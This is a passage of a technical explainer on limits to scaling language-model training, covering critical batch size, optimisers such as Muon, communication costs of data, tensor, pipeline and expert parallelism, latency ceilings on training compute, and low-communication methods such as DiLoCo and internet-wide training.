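The levelling off is harder to reconcile with a square-root law. If the limit stays at 17 million tokens, about 2,000 replicas with 8,000 tokens each would reach it, and more training data would add only serial steps. But at that batch size, 2 billion tokens is only about 120 steps. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that a longer test might give larger values, because the loss jumps when the batch size changes and takes time to recover. Their tolerance of 0.01 is also arbitrary. They leave open whether their curve is compatible with the square-root law.

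Merrill and colleagues also found that the gradient noise scale, which OpenAI's GPT-3 report mentions as a guide to batch size, was several orders of magnitude too low for both models. McCandlish's derivation assumes simple gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. The simplified noise scale also assumes equal curvature in every direction. McCandlish's only language-model test used a single-layer recurrent network, so Merrill's direct measurements are the better guide for transformers.

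Small batches are enough at first, so Merrill and colleagues suggest increasing the batch size during the run. They trained OLMo 1B three times on about 658 billion tokens, including a final stage in which the learning rate fell to zero.

| Batch size (documents) | Steps saved | Final training loss | Error on question-answering tasks (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.5486 | 1.000 |
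| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.008 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.019 |

The run with a growing batch saved 43% of the steps and finished with the lowest training loss, though it did slightly worse on the question-answering tasks than the small-batch run. With one run per method, differences this small could be partly chance. The third run exceeded the measured critical batch size for most of training, yet it took a quarter of the steps and its loss was only 0.002 higher than the small-batch run's. A developer who valued speed might well accept that increase in loss.

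*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) also reports a gentle decline. With 10.4 billion tokens of data, the best loss varied by no more than 0.001 across batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens, and by no more than 0.004 with 2 million included. The paper counts all these sizes as below the critical batch size. Zhang's law puts the limit for this amount of data at about 1.2 million tokens, but that limit is based on extra data rather than extra loss.

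Some recent training runs also increase the batch size partway through. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), for example, describes runs that go from 8 million to 32 million tokens per batch after the first 200 billion tokens.

### Whether newer optimisers raise the limit

The minimum number of steps also depends on the optimisation algorithm, or optimiser. The loss can be shaped like a long, narrow valley, where following even the exact gradient leads mostly across the valley rather than along it towards the lowest point. A step long enough to make good progress along the valley would overshoot its floor. More replicas can't help, because they only make the gradient estimate more accurate. An optimiser that accounts for the valley's shape can reach the lowest point in fewer steps.

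AdamW, the usual choice for language models, partly does this by dividing each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix's gradient is a sum of independent directions, a few of which are usually much stronger than the rest, and Muon rescales them to roughly equal strength.

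*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) compared the optimizers Muon and AdamW by training models with 500 million weights at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, on 8 to 128 chips. Models trained with Muon reached the same loss sooner on a given number of chips, or in a given time on fewer chips. In a model with 1 billion weights, AdamW needed more tokens than Muon at every batch size tested, and the ratio of AdamW's tokens to Muon's did not fall as batches grew.

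This doesn't necessarily mean that Muon has a larger critical batch size. If the ratio is the same at every batch size, Muon reduces the minimum data and the minimum steps by the same factor, so their quotient, Bcrit, stays the same. The run still finishes sooner, but it can't use more replicas. Muon tolerates larger batches than AdamW only where the ratio rises with batch size. Essential AI saw a rise mainly at higher target losses, and a roughly constant ratio at lower ones.

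*Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found that Muon scaled better than AdamW to large batches on a small image-recognition task, yet had a smaller critical batch size, which the paper defines as the size that minimises total gradient computation. Both can be true because an optimiser can be most efficient at a small batch size and still lose less efficiency than its rival at a large one.

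The largest comparison is in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), which trained a model with 72 billion weights, about 8 billion of them active for each token, on 1 trillion tokens. Muon used twice AdamW's batch size for most of the run, which roughly halved the number of steps, and it reached a lower loss and better results on later tests. This result required increasing the batch size gradually early in training. The experiment shows that Muon can use a doubled batch well at this scale, but it doesn't show at what size further increases stop helping.

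Tuning complicates all these comparisons. An optimiser with poor settings can appear to have reached its limit, so some published limits may be too low. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) tested more than 200 rules for adjusting a combination of Muon and AdamW to larger batches, and the best rule varied with the training task. In language modelling, two rules derived from theory did worse than no adjustment at all for batches of 1 million tokens or more. Bergsma and colleagues found that AdamW was similarly sensitive. At their largest batch size, 8,064 sequences, tuning the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, lowered the loss from 2.923 at the standard value to 2.891.

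Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, asked how far a much better optimiser could reduce the number of steps. They used the Gauss-Newton method, which builds a quadratic approximation of the loss that includes interactions between all the weights, then moves towards its minimum. They trained models with 45 million and 150 million weights, using batches so large that larger ones would not have saved more steps. After the same short warm-up with AdamW, Gauss-Newton reached the target loss in 54 steps, while SOAP, another recent curvature-based optimiser, needed 292. A version of Gauss-Newton that ignored interactions between layers needed 78, which suggests that a practical optimiser could gain much of the benefit by treating each layer separately.

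Gauss-Newton also had a much larger critical batch size than the existing optimisers. However, the researchers computed each update by running Muon on the approximation for many sequential steps, each using a fresh part of the batch. The count of 54 excludes these inner steps, so the method as they ran it does not shorten the chain of serial work.

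## How large a training run communication allows

The critical batch size limits how many replicas can usefully train together, so a developer who wants to use more chips has to spread each replica over more of them. A model too large for one chip has to be split across several anyway. The chips within a replica exchange data many times in each training step, and these exchanges limit how much computation fits into a run of a given length.

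### What the chips send

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph analyse a simplified model in which each layer does two matrix multiplications. The first turns a token's list of numbers into a longer list, and the second turns that back into a list of the original length. They leave out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which usually take much less arithmetic.

Suppose a model has 100 such layers, each widening lists of 12,288 numbers to 49,152, the widths they give for Falcon-180B, a 2023 language model. The matrices hold about 121 billion weights. Suppose also that a batch has 4 million tokens and eight chips share the work.

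In tensor parallelism, every chip holds an eighth of each matrix. It receives a token's full list, computes 6,144 of the 49,152 numbers in the longer list, and multiplies them by its part of the second matrix. The result has the full 12,288 entries, but each entry is a partial sum, so the chips must add their results together in an all-reduce before the next layer can start. The backward pass needs another all-reduce per layer.

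In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds 12 or 13 consecutive layers. After running its layers, it sends each token's list to the next chip, and a gradient of the same size comes back during the backward pass. The chips communicate only at the seven boundaries between them.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models. Each layer has several alternative pairs of matrices, called experts, and a small router picks one or a few for each token. If eight chips hold one expert each and every token uses one expert per layer, a token moves to another chip seven times out of eight. Adding chips hardly increases this traffic, because a token moves at most once per layer.

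| Method | Numbers sent per step, with n chips | With 8 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2 × weights × (n − 1) | 1.7 trillion |
| Tensor parallelism | 4 × layers × tokens × list length × (n − 1) | 138 trillion |
| Pipeline parallelism | 2 × tokens × list length × (n − 1) | 0.7 trillion |
| Expert parallelism | 2 × tokens × list length × (layers − 1) × (n − 1)/n | 8.5 trillion |

In this example, tensor parallelism requires about 80 times as much communication as data parallelism and 200 times as much as pipeline parallelism. Eight H100s running at full speed would take about 370 seconds to do the arithmetic for this batch. Each would also receive about 34 terabytes of partial results, at two bytes per number. That would take 76 seconds over NVLink, at 450 gigabytes a second in each direction, but about 690 seconds over an InfiniBand link at 50 gigabytes a second. Epoch AI's *Data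 Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that developers therefore used tensor parallelism only over fast links such as NVLink.

Pipeline traffic shrinks relative to computation as models grow. *Agora* (2026) points out that developers usually increase depth in step with width. If both double and the number of pipeline stages stays the same, each stage does eight times the arithmetic per token but sends only twice as much data.

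Expert parallelism can be slower on a real network than its total traffic suggests, because every chip exchanges data with many others and must wait for the slowest transfer. *X-MoE* (2025) timed this exchange on 8 to 1,024 GPUs of the Frontier supercomputer. The delay was fairly stable between 32 and 256 GPUs but rose sharply beyond that, and some exchanges on 512 and 1,024 GPUs took more than half a second. A rack on Frontier holds up to 256 GPUs, so the likely cause is congestion between racks, where other jobs use the same links. The researchers limited their expert-parallel groups to 256 GPUs.

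### Why it helps to split in several directions

A matrix multiplication has three dimensions: the number of tokens, the length of the input list and the length of the output list. Its individual multiplications fill a box with these dimensions, and each chip takes a smaller box and exchanges data with other chips across its faces. A cube has the least surface of any box with the same volume, so cube-shaped pieces need the least traffic, and thin slabs need much more.

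For example, suppose all three dimensions are 10,000 and the work is divided among 64 chips. The table shows how many numbers are sent in the forward and backward passes combined.

| Cuts along the three dimensions | Numbers sent |
|---|---|
| 64 × 1 × 1 | 12.6 billion |
| 8 × 8 × 1 | 2.8 billion |
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 1.8 billion |

Combining data, pipeline and tensor parallelism reduces traffic for a similar reason. The number of chips is the product of the three degrees of splitting, while the traffic is roughly a sum with one term for each. Falcon-180B's developers used 4,096 GPUs, arranged as 64 replicas with 8 pipeline stages of 8 chips each. In the 121-billion-weight example, this arrangement sends 154 trillion numbers per step, of which 138 trillion can stay on the fast links inside servers. If one chip could hold the whole model, 4,096 single-chip replicas would send about 990 trillion.

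In large clusters, tensor parallelism can split each matrix along both dimensions, so that its traffic grows only as the square root of the number of chips in a group. If total traffic were the only concern, a developer with 16 times as many chips would do best with twice as many replicas, twice as many stages and groups four times as large. Other bottlenecks change these proportions. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that data parallelism has the advantage when latency is the main bottleneck, because it incurs the network delay only twice per batch.

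### Idle time in a pipeline

If a whole batch goes through an eight-stage pipeline in one piece, only one stage works at a time and each is idle for seven eighths of the step. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches and send them through one after another. The last stage still has to wait for the first microbatch to arrive, and the first stage has to wait for gradients to return. With s stages and m microbatches,

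idle share = (s − 1) / (s − 1 + m).

| Microbatches, with 8 stages | Idle share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 8 | 47% |
| 32 | 18% |
| 128 | 5% |

More microbatches mean fewer tokens in each, and a chip must read its weights and update its stored gradients for every microbatch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that an H100 needs about 590 tokens at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy. If Falcon's batch of about 4 million tokens is split across 64 replicas, each microbatch has about 2,000 tokens with 32 microbatches per replica, but only about 500 with 128. A larger batch would solve this, but the critical batch size limits how large the batch can be.

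Developers can also change which layers each chip holds. Suppose three chips share 12 layers. The first chip can take layers 1, 2, 7 and 8 instead of layers 1 to 4, and the others follow the same pattern. Each microbatch then passes through the chips twice, but it reaches the third chip after four layers instead of eight, so the pipeline fills sooner. In the eight-stage example with 32 microbatches, making four passes instead of one cuts idle time from 18% to 5%. Each microbatch then crosses 31 boundaries instead of 7, but the extra communication is usually worth it because pipeline traffic is small.

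In 2024, Penghui Qi and colleagues published a schedule that in principle eliminates the idle time. Earlier stages need only the gradients for their outputs, so a chip can send those first and compute the gradients for its own weights later, when it would otherwise be idle. With eight stages, the schedule needs at least 15 microbatches and about twice the memory.

### The bandwidth limit and the latency limit

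When bandwidth limits a training run, adding chips still speeds it up, because each chip adds its own links to the total bandwidth. But splitting the work among more chips increases the data each one moves relative to the arithmetic it does, so utilisation falls. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With a cube root, eight times as many chips run at half the utilisation and finish four times as fast.

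If latency is the bottleneck, the run time consists of delays that splitting the work into smaller pieces doesn't shorten. Using eight times as many chips then makes the run no faster and cuts utilisation to an eighth of what it was.

Engineers can reduce the delay from communication by sending data while calculation continues. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool for machine-learning systems, assumes by default that 85% of the time spent combining gradients overlaps with the backward pass, so a one-second exchange would add 0.15 seconds to a step.

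Delays can add up even in today's runs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights, on a Swiss supercomputer. The engineers found that many small exchanges, each with a fixed delay, slowed large runs even when the network had bandwidth to spare. They merged small gradient exchanges into fewer large ones. After this and other changes, a fixed job ran about 100 times as fast on 4,096 GPUs as on 32, the smallest number tested. Since that took 128 times as many GPUs, the scaling efficiency was about 80%.

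### Deriving the latency limit

Suppose that a developer has unlimited chips and bandwidth. A token still has to pass through two matrix multiplications per layer on the way forward and two more on the way back, one after another. If each takes at least a fixed delay, then

time per step ≥ 4 × layers × delay.

The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found most efficient. Multiplying steps by time per step and setting the result equal to the length of the run gives

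largest number of weights = batch size × run length / (80 × layers × delay).

They take the delay to be 9 microseconds. In their tests, even very small matrix multiplications on an A100, the predecessor of the H100, took about 4.5 microseconds, and a well-designed network adds a similar delay. With 100 layers, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months (7.9 million seconds) allow about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the run processes 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough to train a model with 4.4 × 10¹⁴ weights. At six FLOP per weight per token, the training run is limited to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

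Present runs are far from this limit. In Falcon's training, a single matrix multiplication on one GPU took about a millisecond, so a few microseconds of delay hardly mattered. Delay becomes important as models grow because larger models need more training tokens. If batch size doesn't grow as fast as the number of tokens, the run has more steps, and each must take less time for the run to finish in the same time.

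A run at the ceiling would use its chips very inefficiently, because it sends work through the layers as quickly as possible instead of keeping every chip busy. Keeping a pipeline with one stage per layer busy takes about two microbatches per layer. Each chip does six multiplications per microbatch, two forward and four backward, so a step takes at least 12 × layers × delay instead of 4 × layers × delay. With steps three times as long, the largest model has a third as many weights and the run uses a ninth as much computation, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

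### Where utilisation starts to fall

On ordinary H100 clusters, bandwidth becomes a problem well before latency. In tensor parallelism, the arithmetic on a square piece of a matrix grows with the square of its width, while the traffic grows only with the width, so halving the width leaves a quarter of the arithmetic but half the traffic. For a server with eight H100s, arithmetic and transfers between servers take equally long at a width of about 26,400, slightly more than the width of a whole layer in the 121-billion-weight example.

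This minimum width and the minimum number of tokens per microbatch together set the smallest piece of work that a server can do efficiently. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combine them with the 20-token rule to estimate the largest run that keeps utilisation high. It is proportional to

(batch size / layers × run length × server speed / smallest efficient piece of work)².

For H100 servers, the result is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A simulation by the same researchers includes several kinds of memory and network delays and searches for the fastest way to split each run. For models that use all their weights for every token, simulated utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain once a run exceeds the same 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Such a run would occupy at least 2.5 million H100s for three months. Epoch AI gives the model's size as around 15 trillion weights.

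The simulated threshold for the older A100 is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸. An H100 server has about three times the arithmetic throughput of an A100 server but only twice the network bandwidth, so its arithmetic units run short of data sooner. Faster chips can therefore lower the scale up to which a cluster works efficiently, though the H100 cluster is still faster.

The simulation assumes that GPUs never fail and always run at constant speed. Both assumptions make the thresholds optimistic.

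### How much the limits depend on batch size and depth

Both limits depend on the square of batch size divided by number of layers, so a modest error in either number can change both limits a lot. The table shows the latency ceiling recalculated with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline: 4 million tokens per batch, 100 layers, 9 microseconds, three months, 20 tokens per weight | 2 × 10³¹ |
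| 200 layers | 6 × 10³⁰ |
| 17 million tokens per batch | 4 × 10³² |
| Six-month run | 9 × 10³¹ |
| Delay of 0.9 microseconds | 2 × 10³³ |
| 200 tokens per weight | 2 × 10³⁰ |

Real developers would increase both batch size and depth for a larger model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the critical batch size to depend on the loss, so in their simulation they assume it grows with the 1/6 power of training compute. They estimate from the Chinchilla models that depth grows at nearly the same rate, so the two effects roughly cancel.

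Under a scaling law from the Chinese company DeepSeek, batch size grows faster, as compute to the power 0.33, and utilisation doesn't start to fall until 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic, partly because DeepSeek trained many of its models on more data than the Chinchilla ratio calls for. Money would run out before a training run reached that scale, since they estimate that even 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 GPU rental prices.

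The square-root law that Zhang and colleagues found (see "How many replicas can usefully train one model") lies between these assumptions. If data grows as the square root of compute, batch size under this law grows as compute to the power of about 0.24. When Epoch AI used the law in the simulation, the onset moved from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

This is probably the best-supported of the three figures, but a run of that size would use more than 10¹⁵ tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many as Zhang's largest run. If the critical batch size instead levels off near 17 million tokens, as Merrill and colleagues' measurements suggest, utilisation could start to fall before 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the baseline simulation already uses batches of about 27 million tokens at that scale.

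Depth is at least as uncertain. The Chinchilla models fit a rule in which doubling the number of weights increases the number of layers by about a fifth, but the researchers who trained them didn't test whether that was the best choice. By this rule, the model at the latency ceiling would have nearly 800 layers, not 100. A wider, shallower model would be easier to train in parallel, because chips can do more of the work on wide matrices at the same time. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* cites experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained transformers with little loss of performance. These results suggest that some layers are unnecessary after training, but they don't show that a model could learn equally well without them from the start.

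In the same article, Epoch makes its own estimate of the latency limit, using quite different inputs. It counts four multiplications per layer in each direction and assumes each takes 13.7 microseconds, 4.5 for the calculation and 9.2 for an all-reduce within a server. This gives a minimum of about 110 microseconds per layer, compared with 36 in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate. Epoch also assumes a nine-month run and batches of 60 million tokens, which people have speculated was GPT-4's batch size. After rounding the delay up to 120 microseconds, it gets a limit of 700 trillion weights and 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

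The two ceilings differ by only a factor of about three, but this agreement is only weak confirmation of either, because several large differences between the estimates cancel. Epoch's model has slower layers, and its figures imply about 850 of them, but its larger batches and longer training run make up for both.

Communication takes longer when a tensor-parallel group extends beyond one server. On a standard InfiniBand network, messages pass up and down a tree of switches. Epoch estimates a delay of about 50 microseconds per multiplication for groups spread over 16 servers, which lowers the limit on training run size to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A mesh network with direct connections between servers could avoid much of the delay but would be more complicated to build.

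### What faster links would change

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated H100 clusters with better hardware. In one case, they divided all delays inside and between GPUs by ten. In another, they connected every GPU in the cluster at NVLink bandwidth. The table shows where utilisation starts to fall.

| Hardware | All weights used for every token (FLOP) | Mixture of experts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
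| Ordinary H100 cluster | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Low latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Global NVLink | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Low latency and global NVLink | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Low latency and unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

For models that use all their weights, low latency alone raises the threshold 5-fold and global NVLink alone raises it 20-fold. Together they raise it 2,500-fold, because when only one is improved, the other soon becomes the bottleneck. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the combined case perhaps unrealistically optimistic, and in their conclusion they expect better links to add at most a factor of 100.

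According to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of GPU performance since 2017. However, software can remove some of the delay. Meta modified Nvidia's communication library to train Llama 3.1 and claims the new version can save tens of microseconds.

### How close real training runs are

When Epoch AI published its analysis of data movement in 2024, the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI expected runs to reach the 2 × 10²⁸ threshold in around three years. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

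If the largest runs use 10²⁷ FLOP, they are at about 1/20 of the H100 threshold and less than 1/20,000 of the latency ceiling. Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, runs would reach the threshold in mid-2028 and the ceiling around the end of 2032. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, similarly forecasts about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ for those of 2028. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so these figures are rough. If the starting figure is off by a factor of two, the dates would change by about five months.

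### Newer hardware, sparser models and longer training

By 2028, few developers are likely to train their largest models on H100 servers. NVLink connects 72 GPUs in one of Nvidia's GB200 racks, compared with eight in an H100 server. A speculative comment on the forum post *My Picture of the Present in AI* suggests that Anthropic may have designed its Mythos model for Google's TPUv7 chips, which come in pods of 9,216.

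Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. A rack with nine times as many chips as a server, and otherwise identical hardware, raises the threshold 81-fold, because it does nine times the work while the smallest efficient piece stays the same. But each GB200 chip also does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, which lowers the threshold about 6-fold if memory speeds up to match and the links between racks don't. The net gain of about 13-fold moves the threshold to roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The calculation is probably optimistic because it ignores limits on the links inside a rack, but the simulated case with NVLink everywhere gave a similar figure. On such hardware, the runs forecast for 2028 could still achieve good utilisation.

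Larger groups do less to raise the latency ceiling. They can keep more exchanges off the slow tree of switches between servers, but every layer still needs its multiplications and transfers done one after another.

Mixture-of-experts models could move the limits either way. A model that uses an eighth of its weights for each token does an eighth as much arithmetic per token as a model of the same total size that uses them all. If it trains on 20 tokens per weight, counting all the weights, and the batch size is unchanged, it needs just as many steps for an eighth of the computation, so the ceiling in FLOP is eight times lower. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, as a guess, that the critical batch size grows as the square root of the number of experts, which would exactly cancel this loss. The ceiling would also stay the same if the best amount of data were 20 tokens per weight in use. In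 the forum forecast, models use about one weight in 8 in 2026 and one in 30 in 2028, so the effect on the ceiling will matter more.

Many developers now train on more than 20 tokens per weight, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 37 per weight. Latency limits the number of training steps and therefore, at a given batch size, the number of tokens. A smaller model does less arithmetic per token, so training on 200 tokens per weight lowers the ceiling tenfold, to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The actual reduction should be smaller, because a smaller model usually has fewer layers and a larger dataset seems to allow larger batches.

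A shortage of data would instead raise the latency ceiling if developers responded by training large models on fewer tokens per weight. The same computation would then take fewer steps, though the models would learn less from each FLOP. The run at the latency ceiling needs 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens, about 18 times the 500 trillion that Epoch AI estimates for all the deduplicated text on the indexed web. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts that the largest models of 2028 will have 4.5 times less data than they should.

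Other constraints may also keep training runs below the latency ceiling. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that electricity and chip production would limit the largest training run possible by 2030 to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is ten times the H100 threshold but about a hundredth of the latency ceiling.

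## Training replicas that communicate rarely

In ordinary data parallelism, every replica waits for an all-reduce before it begins the next training step. The wait is short inside a data centre, where links carry hundreds of gigabits a second. Between data centres, or between volunteers' machines, a link may carry only one gigabit a second, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

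Replicas can instead train separately for many steps before combining their weights. Researchers call this local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method. Federated averaging, a similar method from 2017, trains a shared model on data that stay on people's devices. In their original forms, both methods averaged the replicas' weights after each round.

### How DiLoCo works

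Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted federated averaging to language models. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. Each round has four stages:

1. Every replica starts from the same shared weights and takes H local training steps on its own part of the data, usually with AdamW.
2. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with.
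3. The replicas average these differences in an all-reduce.
4. A second, "outer" optimiser treats the average as a gradient and updates the shared weights, using momentum. All replicas load the result and start the next round.

Suppose two replicas start with a shared weight of 1.00 and finish their local steps at 0.90 and 0.80. The differences are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15, so plain averaging would set the shared weight to 0.85. Momentum also includes the averages from earlier rounds, giving less weight to older ones. DiLoCo uses a variant called Nesterov momentum. With momentum of 0.9 and an outer learning rate of 0.4, the first round moves the weight by only 0.114. If every later average is also 0.15, the moves grow towards 0.6 per round. If the averages keep changing sign, they mostly cancel. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging did much worse than Nesterov momentum.

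A DiLoCo replica can be as large as a data centre and use ordinary data, tensor and pipeline parallelism internally, while communicating only rarely with other replicas.

### What rare exchanges save

At four bytes per weight, the differences for a model with 10 billion weights take up 40 gigabytes. Two replicas exchanging them over a link of 1 gigabit a second wait 320 seconds, as long as for an ordinary gradient exchange of that size. DiLoCo saves time because the replicas wait only once every many steps. The table assumes that each step takes 0.8 seconds of computing, the figure that *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) uses for a model of this size.

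| Steps between exchanges | Waiting per step | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 seconds | 0.25% |
| 30 | 10.7 seconds | 7% |
| 100 | 3.2 seconds | 20% |
| 500 | 0.64 seconds | 56% |

Charles and colleagues also simulated how much bandwidth such a model needs to keep its chips computing 95% of the time. Ordinary data parallelism needs 222 gigabits a second, DiLoCo with 100 local steps needs 23, and DiLoCo with 300 local steps needs 9 gigabits a second.

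### What they cost in model quality

The 2023 experiment used a model with 150 million weights. After 24,000 ordinary training steps, the researchers continued training in four ways and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. The times exclude communication.

| Continued training | Time | Computation | Perplexity |
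|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 steps | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| 64,000 steps, 8 times the batch | 1 | 8 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas, 64,000 steps each, exchange every 500 | 1 | 8 | 15.02 |
| 512,000 steps | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than the larger batch while making 500 times fewer exchanges. Part of its lead may come from tuning, because the researchers searched for good outer settings but left the settings for ordinary steps unchanged. Running eight times as many steps in sequence gave the best model, but training took eight times as long.

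Charles and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They tuned both methods for models of up to 2.4 billion weights, then used the resulting scaling laws to choose settings for two larger models. All models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, except the smallest, which used fewer. DiLoCo replicas synchronized every 30 steps. The table shows the loss.

| Weights | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
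|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

At 10 billion weights, two replicas did slightly better than ordinary training. A single DiLoCo replica also did, with no other replicas to exchange with, so the gain must come from the outer momentum. The single replica is therefore a better baseline for measuring the harm from training separately. Four replicas had 2.1% more loss than one at 35 million weights and 0.5% more at 10 billion. Longer gaps between exchanges also did less harm to larger models.

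Communicating rarely makes training less effective because the replicas drift apart. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that as replicas take more local steps between synchronisations, the average change in their weights points less in the direction that tightly synchronised training would take. This seems manageable for a few data centres, but the scaling tests don't show whether it would be for hundreds of replicas of a very large model.

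### The steps that remain

Each replica must still take its local steps one after another, so a run of 64,000 one-second steps takes nearly 18 hours even if the exchanges are instant.

DiLoCo can reduce the number of steps indirectly, because it works well with larger batches. The laws that Charles and colleagues fitted imply that, at 10 billion weights, the batch size with the lowest loss is about 2.1 times as large for one DiLoCo replica as for ordinary training, 3.2 times for two and 4.6 times for four. With a fixed amount of data, the number of steps falls by the same factor, which reduces the serial work. However, a single replica provides the 2.1-fold reduction without splitting the run, and going from one replica to four reduces the steps by a further factor of about 2.2.

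Communicating rarely also does not reduce the delays inside a step, which set the latency ceiling described in "How large a training run communication allows". DiLoCo raises that ceiling only to the extent that it allows larger batches.

### Spreading the exchange over time

Even with rare exchanges, the original DiLoCo sends all the weights at once and stops training until they arrive. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. The replicas exchange a few layers at a time, which lowers the peak load on the link. They keep training while the data travel, then blend the incoming weights with their own. They also send each difference as a 4-bit number, but add the numbers up at full precision.

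The researchers trained a model with 1 billion weights on 250 billion tokens, using two replicas that exchanged each layer every 100 local steps. The loss was 2.45, the same as with ordinary training, and the replicas exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. The researchers estimated that the run would take 6.75 hours with unlimited bandwidth and 8.75 hours at 1 gigabit a second, compared with 1,097 hours for ordinary data parallelism at that speed.

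Sending data in the background also makes latency less important. In tests on a model with 500 million weights, letting an exchange take as long as 10 training steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. A delay of a tenth of a second between continents has little effect on this kind of training, though it would be far too slow for communication within a layer.

### Training over the internet

Several groups have trained models on machines scattered across the internet. In the largest such run described here, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained Covenant-72B with anonymous participants who could join and leave freely. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, enough to hold a replica.

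Participants took 30 local steps per round, then sent only the 64 largest values in each block of 4,096 differences, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This averages 14 bits for every 64 weights, 146 times less than sending every difference at 32 bits. Each participant saved what it had left out and added it to the next round's differences, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent. A full set of differences would take up 288 gigabytes, but the compressed version is about 2 gigabytes and uploads in 16 seconds at 1 gigabit a second. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced this method, mentions about 4.5 minutes of computing per round in one internet deployment.

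Because anyone could take part, a validator tested whether each submission lowered the loss on small samples of data. To catch participants who copied someone else's work, it also checked whether each submission lowered the loss more on the participant's assigned data than on other data.

The table compares the model with two earlier models trained over the internet and two trained in data centres. The computation column uses six FLOP per weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

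| Model | Training | Weights | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

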